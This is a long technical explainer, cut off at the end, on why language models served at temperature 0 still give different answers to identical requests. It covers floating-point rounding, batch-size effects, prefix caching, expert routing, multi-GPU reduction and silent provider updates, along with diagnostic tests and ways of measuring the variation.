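# Nondeterminism in language model outputs: defect or accepted cost of performance

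## What "the same answer twice" means

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on their own servers and take requests over the internet. Running a trained model is called inference. A user who sends the same request twice may get two different answers, even with the temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness, at 0. This is called nondeterminism, which means getting different outputs from requests that are identical as far as the user can control them.

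Repeated answers can differ in substance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard legal questions to three leading models of the time, twenty times each, with identical text and temperature 0. One question, distilled from a U.S. appeals case, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Some of GPT-4o's answers found the restriction narrow enough and ruled for one party, while others found it too broad and ruled for the opponent. The answers from Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 were also split between the two parties.

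Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He, argues that this kind of variation at temperature 0 is a defect with a known cause, and that engineers should stop tolerating it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that identical outputs are the wrong default goal for a system that is probabilistic by nature.

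### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four. A customer-support assistant can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, and the logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

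p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of candidate i, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The same four logits give quite different odds at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
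| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then draws one token at random with these odds, which is called sampling. A temperature of exactly 0 would require dividing by zero, so most software treats it as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one. This is called greedy decoding. In the toy case, it yields "look up order" every time, as long as that token's logit remains the highest.

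Sampling can be repeatable too, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose entire sequence is determined by a starting number called the seed. If the four probabilities at temperature 1 are laid end to end between 0 and 1, a draw of 0.70 falls between 0.637 and 0.839 and selects "escalate". The same draw will select it again whenever the probabilities are the same. SGLang, an open-source engine for running models, accepts a seed with each request, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents the seed as a way to get repeatable output above temperature 0. Temperature 0 is therefore not necessary for repeatable output, and the legal questions show that it is not sufficient either.

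Many current models do not let users set the temperature. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often run at a fixed internal setting. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that gave models a graduate economics exam, OpenAI's own interface rejects a request that sets the temperature of such a model, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. The gateway OpenRouter accepted a temperature for GPT-5.5 without an error, but the model ran on its default. A user can therefore believe that sampling is off when it is not.

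After picking a token, the software appends it to the text and computes new logits for the next one. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

This loop has two stages. During prefill, the software processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called keys and values, in the KV cache. imec's *What is your GPU* describes how prefill builds this cache and how each decode step reads it and adds an entry. Lockwood, in online notes on inference hardware, points out that decode consists mostly of loading the model's weights and the cache from memory.

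That explains much of the appeal of batching, which means processing several requests together. Each request needs its own cache, but the whole batch can share one loading of the weights. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the gain with the small open model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Handling one request at a time produced about 140 tokens per second. Letting the engine fill the batch continuously raised that to 17,686 and cut the computed GPU cost per million output tokens from $7.96 to about six cents, a factor of 127. All the requests were waiting when the test began, which inflated the gain, and the recorded latency rose from 1.8 to 6.5 seconds. Even so, providers with paying customers are unlikely to give up savings that large without good reason.

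Real requests arrive irregularly, so servers use dynamic batching, which groups whatever requests are present at a given moment. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* describes a version that reschedules the batch at every generation step, replacing finished requests with new ones. A request may therefore share the GPU with one set of requests for its tenth token and a different set for its eleventh.

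### Sampling, serving and changes to the model

Developers include sampling on purpose because varied text is often better, and users can turn it down or fix the seed where the provider allows it. The dispute is instead about variation that remains when the model and sampling settings stay the same, because the logits themselves differ slightly from one run to the next. GPUs round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and the make-up of the batch can affect that order. This variation is an unintended by-product of serving many people quickly.

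*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) isolates variation that does not come from sampling. Some providers return the probabilities of the top candidate tokens along with the answer, and these are computed before any token is drawn at random. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded these probabilities, which fluctuated around a steady average. Sampling cannot explain the fluctuation, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from batching and how much from requests reaching different machines.

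A provider may also alter the model by retraining it, compressing it to save money, or editing the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. This causes a lasting shift in the average. To look for such shifts, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months, and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might have expected the most stability. However, the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software or hardware, and no provider confirmed the nature of a change. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. Serving variation and model updates are distinct in principle, but a customer who gets different answers in March and June often cannot tell which one caused the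 difference.

An agent is a system that lets a model call tools and act on the results. If the order database it queries changes between two runs, the model receives different text the second time. Hydari and Iqbal rightly treat this as a separate matter, because the model call has not really been repeated and fixing the seed does not stop the database from changing.

### Three standards of sameness

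Two answers can be "the same" in more than one sense. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards, which they order from strict to weak.

Bitwise determinism requires identical output, bit for bit, on every run under stated conditions. In a test described in Horace He's essay, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, failed this standard. It answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Replacing some of the kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, made all 1,000 answers identical, so the model passed the test.

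Distributional reproducibility allows individual outputs to differ but requires the frequencies of different outcomes to stay the same. Suppose the support assistant runs at temperature 1 without a fixed seed. About 637 of 1,000 identical requests lead to an order lookup on Monday, and about 637 do again on Friday. Any particular request may lead to a lookup on one day and not the other, so the assistant meets this standard but not the bitwise one. The counts need not match exactly, because random draws vary. Verma uses a similar standard for aggregate scores, requiring repeated runs to agree within an interval declared in advance.

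Semantic stability allows the wording to differ as long as the meaning or the task result stays the same. Suppose that after a server upgrade the Feynman answers split evenly between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". The frequencies have changed a great deal, so the answers fail the distributional standard. They are still semantically stable for a reader who wants to know the city, because Queens is part of New York City.

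Whether meaning has stayed the same depends on the task, and someone has to decide how to check. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The test cases may have differed each time, but the success rate stayed close to 96%. For ten of the requirements, however, the number of valid test cases changed between runs. An average can hide losses on some items behind gains on others, so Verma recommends comparing the same items before and after a change instead of comparing only the totals. The amount of changed text is also a poor guide to whether meaning has changed. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and another for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries are nearly identical as text but return different sets of customers.

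Meeting a stricter standard also does not always mean meeting the weaker ones. Bitwise determinism guarantees the other two standards while its conditions hold, but distributional reproducibility does not guarantee semantic stability. Suppose a model's answers to a legal question favour the first party in 14 of 20 calls, every week. Its frequencies are perfectly reproducible, yet a litigant who asks once gets a ruling that might have gone the other way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave the arguments, so someone who read only one would have had no warning that the model could also reach the opposite conclusion.

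The questions came from cases in which the judges had split two to one, so the rates of instability, from 10.6% of questions for Claude 3.5 to 50.4% for Gemini 1.5, are weak evidence about easy questions. For hard questions, the example shows that stable frequencies and stable meaning are separate requirements.

### What counts as the input

A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input, so whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as the input. Horace He lists four statements that seem to conflict but that he considers all true: some GPU kernels are nondeterministic; the kernels that a language model uses to compute its logits are deterministic; a whole inference server can therefore be described as deterministic; and its users still get nondeterministic results.

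Whether two inputs are the same depends on whether we mean the server's input, which is the entire batch of requests, or the user's, which is a single request. If an engineer could collect every request present at noon and run them all again in the same arrangement, each would get the same answer as before. But a user can't see or control the other requests in the batch, and they will be different by three in the morning. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in a setting where the output is an action. Among 188 test queries that asked a model to call a software function, two produced a different call when only the arrangement of the batch changed. Whether that rate of about one in a hundred is tolerable depends on what the function does.

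He's second statement needs a qualification. Qi and colleagues distinguish configuration variation, which appears when the batch or hardware set-up changes, from repeat variation, which appears when everything visible is held fixed. They found repeat variation on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, while running a single request with greedy decoding. The default software for one part of the computation produced different token sequences on repeated runs, and disabling it made the runs identical. So the kernels are deterministic in many installations but not all, and an operator has to check.

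The input also includes more than the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed. Verma's list of what an exact replay must record includes the model revision, the exact bytes of the prompt, the engine and driver versions, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the cache state, the order of requests, the other requests in the batch, and the state of the random number generator. Verma says these controls are necessary but do not guarantee an exact replay. The customer of a hosted model typically controls the prompt, the name of the model version, and some of the sampling settings.

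For this reason, the word "deterministic" means little without a list of what has to stay fixed. *CoRun* (2026), a proposal for a repeatable serving system, relies on distinguishing two properties of kernels. A batch-invariant kernel gives a token the same result whatever the batch's size and the token's position in it. A position-invariant kernel also gives the same result in any position, but only while the batch keeps the same shape, so the operator has to hold that shape constant. Joshi and colleagues have doubts about bitwise determinism as a goal, but they define the term from the user's side, saying that identical prompts should give identical outputs regardless of what else the system is doing. He's essay uses the same definition. The two sides therefore agree on what a repeatable answer would be but disagree about whether a provider should supply one.

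## Why identical requests get different answers

An engineer investigating why an answer changed checks the settings first, because some services accept a temperature of 0 and then ignore it. Many engines can list the top candidates for each token with their log-probabilities. If the model sometimes emits a token that wasn't at the top of its list, sampling is still on. If every token was at the top and the answers still differ, the logits must have changed, and the engineer next checks the arithmetic that produced them.

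The simplest next step is to test a single GPU that handles one request at a time. The engineer can then add back the features of a real service, such as other requests, stored results and extra GPUs, and see which one makes the answers vary.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The popular format bfloat16 spends 16 bits on each number. Only seven of them hold the binary digits after the leading one, as Yuan, Li and colleagues explain in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), an early version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are therefore 2 apart. The format has no 257, and the hardware rounds it to 256. This makes the result of an addition depend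 on its grouping:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping makes no difference, a property called associativity. Floating-point addition is non-associative.

Real kernels usually keep their running totals in a 32-bit format with 23 stored binary digits. The same rounding error occurs there with larger numbers: adding 1 twice to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. A 64-bit format does not remove the problem either. Horace He's essay for Thinking Machines Lab takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all tiny.

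A kernel that adds in 32 bits often rounds its result back to bfloat16 before the next operation. Two 32-bit totals that differ only in their last digit nearly always round to the same bfloat16 number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and end up a whole bfloat16 step apart.

### Threads that finish in random order

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two runs of the same request. The older explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and whichever thread finishes first adds its result first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing that thread scheduling determines the order of addition. The essay by He quotes their paper, without naming it, as an example of the view He disputes.

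The older explanation does describe something that GPUs can do. When 100 cores each hold one number and have to combine them into a single total, they can use an operation called an atomic add. It guarantees that every number is included, but the order of addition depends on which core is ready first, so the total may differ between runs.

He tested whether matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's computation, behaves like this. The test multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random bfloat16 numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and compared each product with a reference. All 1,000 matched it to the last bit, although the GPU was using many threads and rounding constantly.

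The results match because programmers have mostly written these kernels without atomic adds. Often there are enough separate sums for each core to compute its own, so no two cores add to the same total. When several cores have to share one sum, the kernel can split it into parts. For example, five cores can each add 20 of 100 numbers in parallel, and the kernel then adds the five subtotals in a fixed order. According to He, a typical forward pass (the computation that turns the text so far into logits) contains no atomic adds.

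Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested whole models rather than a single matrix multiplication, running a workload of agent tasks twice on each of ten combinations of model, number format and engine. Requests went through one at a time, and the server reused nothing from earlier ones. All 277,280 tokens and their log-probabilities matched between the two runs, so thread timing caused no variation in those set-ups. It may still do so elsewhere, since Qi and colleagues found an H100 set-up where repeated runs differed with nothing else changed. Engineers therefore have reason to repeat one request alone before investigating other causes.

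### The size of the batch

Requests processed together can affect each other's results. A kernel divides its work according to the size of its input, and this can change the order of addition within each request. *CoRun* illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it to use both cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With 256, 0, 1 and 1 in bfloat16, the row gives 258 when processed alone and 256 when processed with three others.

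In matrix multiplication, this kind of splitting is called split-K. Each number in the output is a sum of products along a shared dimension, K, and a kernel normally divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. In an example from He, an output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 × 128 has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. A fast kernel may therefore also split each sum along K and combine the partial sums at the end. A smaller batch means fewer tiles, so there is more reason to split. Small batches can also lead the software to use a different matrix instruction, which may add in a different order internally.

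Attention lets each new token draw on earlier ones by combining the keys and values in the KV cache, which may hold thousands of entries. During decode, each request contributes only one new token, so unless the batch is large, there is little other work to spread across the GPU's cores. The kernel then divides the cache itself, a method called split-KV. The kernel might split a cache of 1,000 entries into four parts of 250 when the GPU is quiet and two parts of 500 when it is busier, which changes how the additions are grouped.

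He demonstrates the effect of batch size by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds huge positive and negative products that nearly cancel. But each version gives the same numbers when rerun, so the difference comes from the batch size. He expects the same effect on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

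Other users' requests change the shape of the batch, which changes the order in which the numbers for each token are added. Their text does not leak into the answer this way because, as *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out, a token's sums contain only numbers from its own request.

The Feynman test on Qwen3-235B, described in the previous section, shows the effect on real text. The 1,000 runs produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. Eight runs produced "New York City" at token 103, so they can account for at most eight of the 80 answers. The other 992 runs were still identical at that point and must have later diverged into at least 72 distinct answers.

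The variation disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, which is strong evidence that a changing order of addition caused it. However, the new kernels fixed the order in every part of the model at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the variation came from split-K, split-KV or anything else.

An engineer can run a similar test with vLLM, an open-source engine. Its documentation says that output can be made reproducible by either turning off multiprocessing, which makes the scheduling of requests deterministic, or enabling a batch-invariant mode. If answers vary under load and either setting stops the variation, dynamic batching is the likely cause.

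### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token regardless of its exact probability. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded such a case in bfloat16, where two runs on the same question had produced the same text up to that point. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

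The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "know" led by ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. The gaps among the other four listed candidates were the same in both runs. Consecutive bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one word's logit accounts for the entire difference.

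From here the two runs have different inputs, one containing "know" and the other "have", so the next logits can differ by far more than rounding error. The remaining text may reach the same conclusion in a different way or reach a different conclusion.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, through the small model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, and some matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again. The first difference is unlikely to occur at any given token, but a long answer has many tokens where it can occur.

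The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) roughly models each layer as adding a relative error of one part in ten million, which gives about eight parts in a million after 80 layers. That estimate may suit 32-bit arithmetic, but it is much too low for models that pass bfloat16 numbers between layers, because a single rounding to bfloat16 can change a value by up to one part in 256.

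Finer rounding prevents most of the flips, as expected if rounding causes them. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. More than 90% of the problems produced diverging answers in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. In reasoning models, the top two candidates are often especially close, and long answers give small errors more chances to change the output.

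### Prefix caching

If answers still vary when each request runs alone, the cause may be data the server has kept from earlier requests. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and an agent resends its whole transcript at every step. Prefix caching saves the keys and values for that shared opening so that the server does not have to compute them again.

Reusing a stored result can change how a kernel groups its additions, which matters because computer arithmetic is not exact. He gives the example of an attention kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. A prompt of 128 new tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With five blocks instead of four, the kernel adds the numbers in a different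 order.

Patodiya measured the effect of caching on 80 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated software tools. Each task, or episode, took about ten requests. Decoding was greedy, the seed was fixed and the batch size was one, so neither sampling nor batching could cause differences. Runs without caching were identical. Turning caching on changed the agent's course in 36.2% of episodes for the small model Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights, and in 75.0% with the weights compressed to about four bits each. Those figures come from running the episodes in one order. The averages over ten random orders were 37.4% and 82.5%.

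Compressing the model's weights from 16 bits to four, known as quantization, increased caching's typical effect on the gap between the top two candidate tokens from 0.028 logits to 0.16. It did not make near-ties more common, since about 0.6% of tokens had a gap of less than 0.1 logits in both formats. With four-bit weights, caching changed the top choice for two of the three tokens with a gap below 0.01 logits, but for none of the 8,038 with a gap above 3.

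Patodiya also converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit file and ran them through the ordinary 16-bit kernels, and the share of changed episodes fell to 33.4%. The increase therefore came mostly from the arithmetic that the engine, llama.cpp, uses for compressed weights, rather than from the loss of detail in the weights. Other engines may behave differently.

Users are more likely to notice the same workload giving different results on Monday and Tuesday, with caching on both days, than a difference between caching on and caching off. In llama.cpp, this variation came mainly from an additional store of past conversations that is on by default. When the workload ran again, 31 of 80 episodes changed with the store active, compared with one when it was disabled. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, all the variation within each path disappeared. The server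 was deterministic, but its answers depended on cached history that the user could not see.

With four-bit weights, caching changed the text of 45.4% of answers to 500 school mathematics problems, but it did not make the answers less accurate overall. Nine wrong answers became right and three right answers became wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. In a similar comparison on the same benchmark, Verma found changed text on 34 to 47% of prompts, again with little net change in accuracy. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, since Patodiya found differences on only 3.5% of such problems with 16-bit weights. Whether caching affects agents' success remains unknown, because the models in the agent study solved too few tasks to tell.

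### Expert routing

Small rounding differences can also grow in mixture-of-experts models, where many layers contain separate sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Lu notes that when two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one gets the token. The token then goes through different weights, which can change the layer's output much more than the rounding did.

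Routing can also make an answer depend on the content of other requests in the batch. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert may process. Lu gives the limit as the number of tokens in the batch times a capacity factor, divided by the number of experts. With 64 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert accepts eight tokens. If nine tokens are routed to the same expert, one of them has to skip it. Which tokens skip an expert depends on what the other users wrote, so keeping the batch size constant would not make the answer repeatable.

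A server could even be designed so that a request's output depends on the other requests in its batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes speeding up decoding by using fewer experts per batch. Each token always gets its few highest-scoring experts, and can then use others that the batch has already activated for other tokens. Even perfect numerical precision would not remove this variation, because the other tokens help determine which calculation the model performs.

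Expert routing was an early explanation for GPT-4's nondeterminism. In an August 2023 blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, the developer Sherman Chann reported that GPT-4's answers at temperature 0 varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, but Chann conjectured that tokens from different users were competing for experts.

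The conjecture was reasonable at the time, but the evidence for it was indirect. Later work showed that batching also causes variation in models without experts, such as the Llama model that Gond and colleagues tested, so variation alone does not reveal a model's architecture. Qwen3-235B, the model in He's experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model. Once the kernels added in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched, so routing was not an independent source of variation on that server, though it may have amplified the rounding differences before the change.

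### Different GPUs and groups of GPUs

A large provider has many machines, and two identical requests may reach different ones. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that the same software selects different matrix-multiplication kernels on different GPUs, and these kernels add numbers in different orders. The exact arithmetic of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, is also not fully specified. When they used standard 32-bit arithmetic and made the order of addition depend only on the shape of the problem, the model's linear layers gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU. This cause is recognisable because each machine can give the same answer every time and still differ from another machine.

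Models that are too large or too slow for one GPU run on several. They commonly use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU computes part of a sum and the group then combines the parts. Two GPUs would add eight numbers as two groups of four, while four GPUs would add them as four groups of two. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies this difference in grouping as a reason outputs change with the number of GPUs, even under greedy decoding. Kernels that are invariant only to batch size do not prevent these changes.

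Even when the number of GPUs stays the same, how they combine their partial sums can affect the result. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes partial sums to its neighbour until they have gone all the way round. To keep every GPU busy, different sections of the data start at different points on the ring, so one section may be added in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. If a request moves to another slot in the batch, its numbers can end up in a different section and be added in a different order. Gond and colleagues therefore list ring all-reduce as neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant. Some tree-based methods are both, because they combine the partial sums in a fixed pattern.

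### Silent updates

The remaining possibility is that the provider has changed the model or the software around it. Timing helps identify such a change, because an update causes a lasting shift of the kind Chauvin and colleagues looked for, while batching and caching make answers fluctuate from one request to the next.

According to Lu, OpenAI's interface returns a code called the system fingerprint, which is meant to change when the configuration behind the model does. A new fingerprint is a good reason to suspect an update, but outputs can still differ when the fingerprint stays the same.

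Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can do all the tests below in order. A customer of a hosted service can usually do only the first and the last, and only if the provider returns log-probabilities.

| Cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling still on | The model sometimes emits a token that was not the top candidate | Request log-probabilities and compare each token with the top of its list |
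| Thread timing | Answers vary even when one request runs alone | Repeat the request on one GPU with caching off |
| Batch size | Answers are stable on a quiet server and vary under load | Compare the request alone and under load, then enable batch-invariant kernels |
| Prefix caching | Answers depend on what the server processed earlier | Turn caching off, or restore the same cache state before each run |
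| Expert routing | Answers change with the content of other requests, even at a fixed batch size | Keep the batch size and the request's slot fixed, and change only the other requests |
| Different GPUs | Each machine repeats its own answer, but the machines disagree | Run the request alone on each type of GPU with the same software |
| Multi-GPU communication | Answers change with the number of GPUs or the request's slot in the batch | Use one GPU if the model fits, or switch to a fixed-order all-reduce |
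| Silent update | Answers shift on a certain date and stay shifted | Send a fixed prompt regularly and track its average log-probabilities and any fingerprint |

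## Measuring how much answers vary

Engineers measure variation by sending the same request many times and comparing the answers. The result depends heavily on what they compare. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had GPT-4o answer 250 multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature 0. The text of the ten answers varied on every question, but the model chose the same option all ten times on 95% of the questions.

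### Four measures

The strictest measure is the exact match, which counts two answers as the same only if every character agrees. It tests bitwise determinism of the text but not of the logits, since two runs can produce the same words from slightly different logits. The match rate depends on how many runs have to agree. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two runs will match 90.5% of the time, but ten runs will all match only 60% of the time. Atil and colleagues report the share of questions on which all ten runs agree, so their figures would probably be lower with twenty runs.

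A looser measure compares only the extracted answer, such as the chosen option or the final number, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". It tests whether the meaning of the answer stays the same on tasks with a short answer that a program can extract, and its accuracy depends on that program. Atil and colleagues warn that their program contains many hard-coded rules.

The position of the first token at which two runs differ also tests bitwise determinism, and it shows how long the runs matched. Up to that point the model has read the same text in both runs, so a researcher can compare the probabilities it gave each token and detect numerical noise that didn't change the output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does this over 50 runs and stops at the first position where any run differs. The standard error of a standard deviation σ measured from N runs is roughly σ/√(2(N − 1)),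 so 50 runs give the spread of a token's probability with a standard error of about 10%.

Finally, an evaluator can partly check distributional reproducibility by running a whole test several times and comparing the total scores. If the scores shift by more than chance would explain, the frequencies of right and wrong answers have changed. Steady scores do not prove that the frequencies stayed the same on every question.

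### How small risks add up

If every token has the same small chance p of flipping to a different one, an answer of n tokens diverges with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of diverging between runs, a 1,000-token answer diverges 63% of the time. At 0.01% per token, the figure falls to about 10%, but it is 63% again for a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens. Long answers can therefore differ often between runs even when divergence at any given token is very unlikely.

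Gond and colleagues compared answers generated with and without other traffic and found long matching openings. A flip rate of about 0.3% per token would produce a similar pattern, with half of the answers diverging within about 230 tokens and one in five matching for all 512.

The formula fails after the first flip. If flips occurred at a constant rate, the second matching stretch would be as long as the first, but in that test it was usually close to zero. The formula can therefore estimate how many answers will diverge, but not how different they will be.

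The chance of a flip also varies from token to token. In Horace He's experiment with the Feynman prompt, all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, and eight diverged at the next one. A uniform flip rate of 0.01% would have produced about ten flips across the 102,000 tokens before that point. The positions of near-ties depend on the prompt, so running 100 prompts ten times each usually gives a better estimate than running ten prompts 100 times each.

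### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Atil and colleagues tested five models in use in 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The sets had 100 to 282 questions each, on subjects from European history to accounting. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

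The paper also reports a gap of up to about 70 points between a "best possible" and a "worst possible" score, both calculated from all ten runs together. The best possible score counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral on 100 college mathematics questions, these scores were 75% and 3%. No actual run came near either, and the median run scored 31.5%. The gap means that Mixtral got 72 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. That is a lot of instability, but people sometimes mistake the gap for the difference in score between two runs.

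Stability varied by task. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of the logical deduction questions, but on only 50% of the college mathematics questions. Longer outputs were less stable, as the compounding formula predicts. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its results were deterministic, which suggests that the variation came from the hosting and not the model.

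Customers can measure how much a model's answers vary once the effect of sampling is removed. The German consultancy trendig published such a test in October 2026, *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* ("I tried to get a language model to repeat itself"). It sent one short prompt to GPT-4.1 mini 100 times under each of six settings, one request after another so that its own requests would not share a batch. At temperature 1 without a seed, all 100 answers were different. Fixing the seed reduced this to 26 distinct answers. At temperature 0, there were 27 without a seed and 30 with a fixed one. Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to 0 are different ways of removing the effect of sampling, and they left about the same amount of variation. These counts come from one prompt and one model, but the method would work for any service that lets customers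 set the temperature and seed.

### Reasoning models and number formats

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much scores varied across their twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. They used greedy decoding on two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 500 from MATH500. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations, in percentage points.

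| Model | AIME, bfloat16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure usually quoted, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though its text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. The set-ups also differed in hardware, so a customer whose requests always reach the same type of machine may see less variation.

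Answer length varied too. For the model in the first row, the standard deviation in length on an AIME problem averaged about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16, compared with about 200 for the ordinary Qwen model. Since providers commonly charge by the token, the same question can cost quite different amounts on different days.

Scores still vary across set-ups when sampling at a higher temperature, but averaging over more runs reduces the variation. At temperature 0.7, the first model's AIME score, averaged over 16 runs, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups in bfloat16. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4 points. The 32-bit format varied slightly more over the same number of runs, at 0.7 points, so the remaining variation was probably due to chance. Yuan and colleagues recommend either reporting an average over many sampled runs with error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single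 greedy run.

### Variation as a temperature

It would be convenient to have one number for how random a service is when its temperature is 0. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose to express it as a temperature:

T_bg = E_I [T_n(I)]

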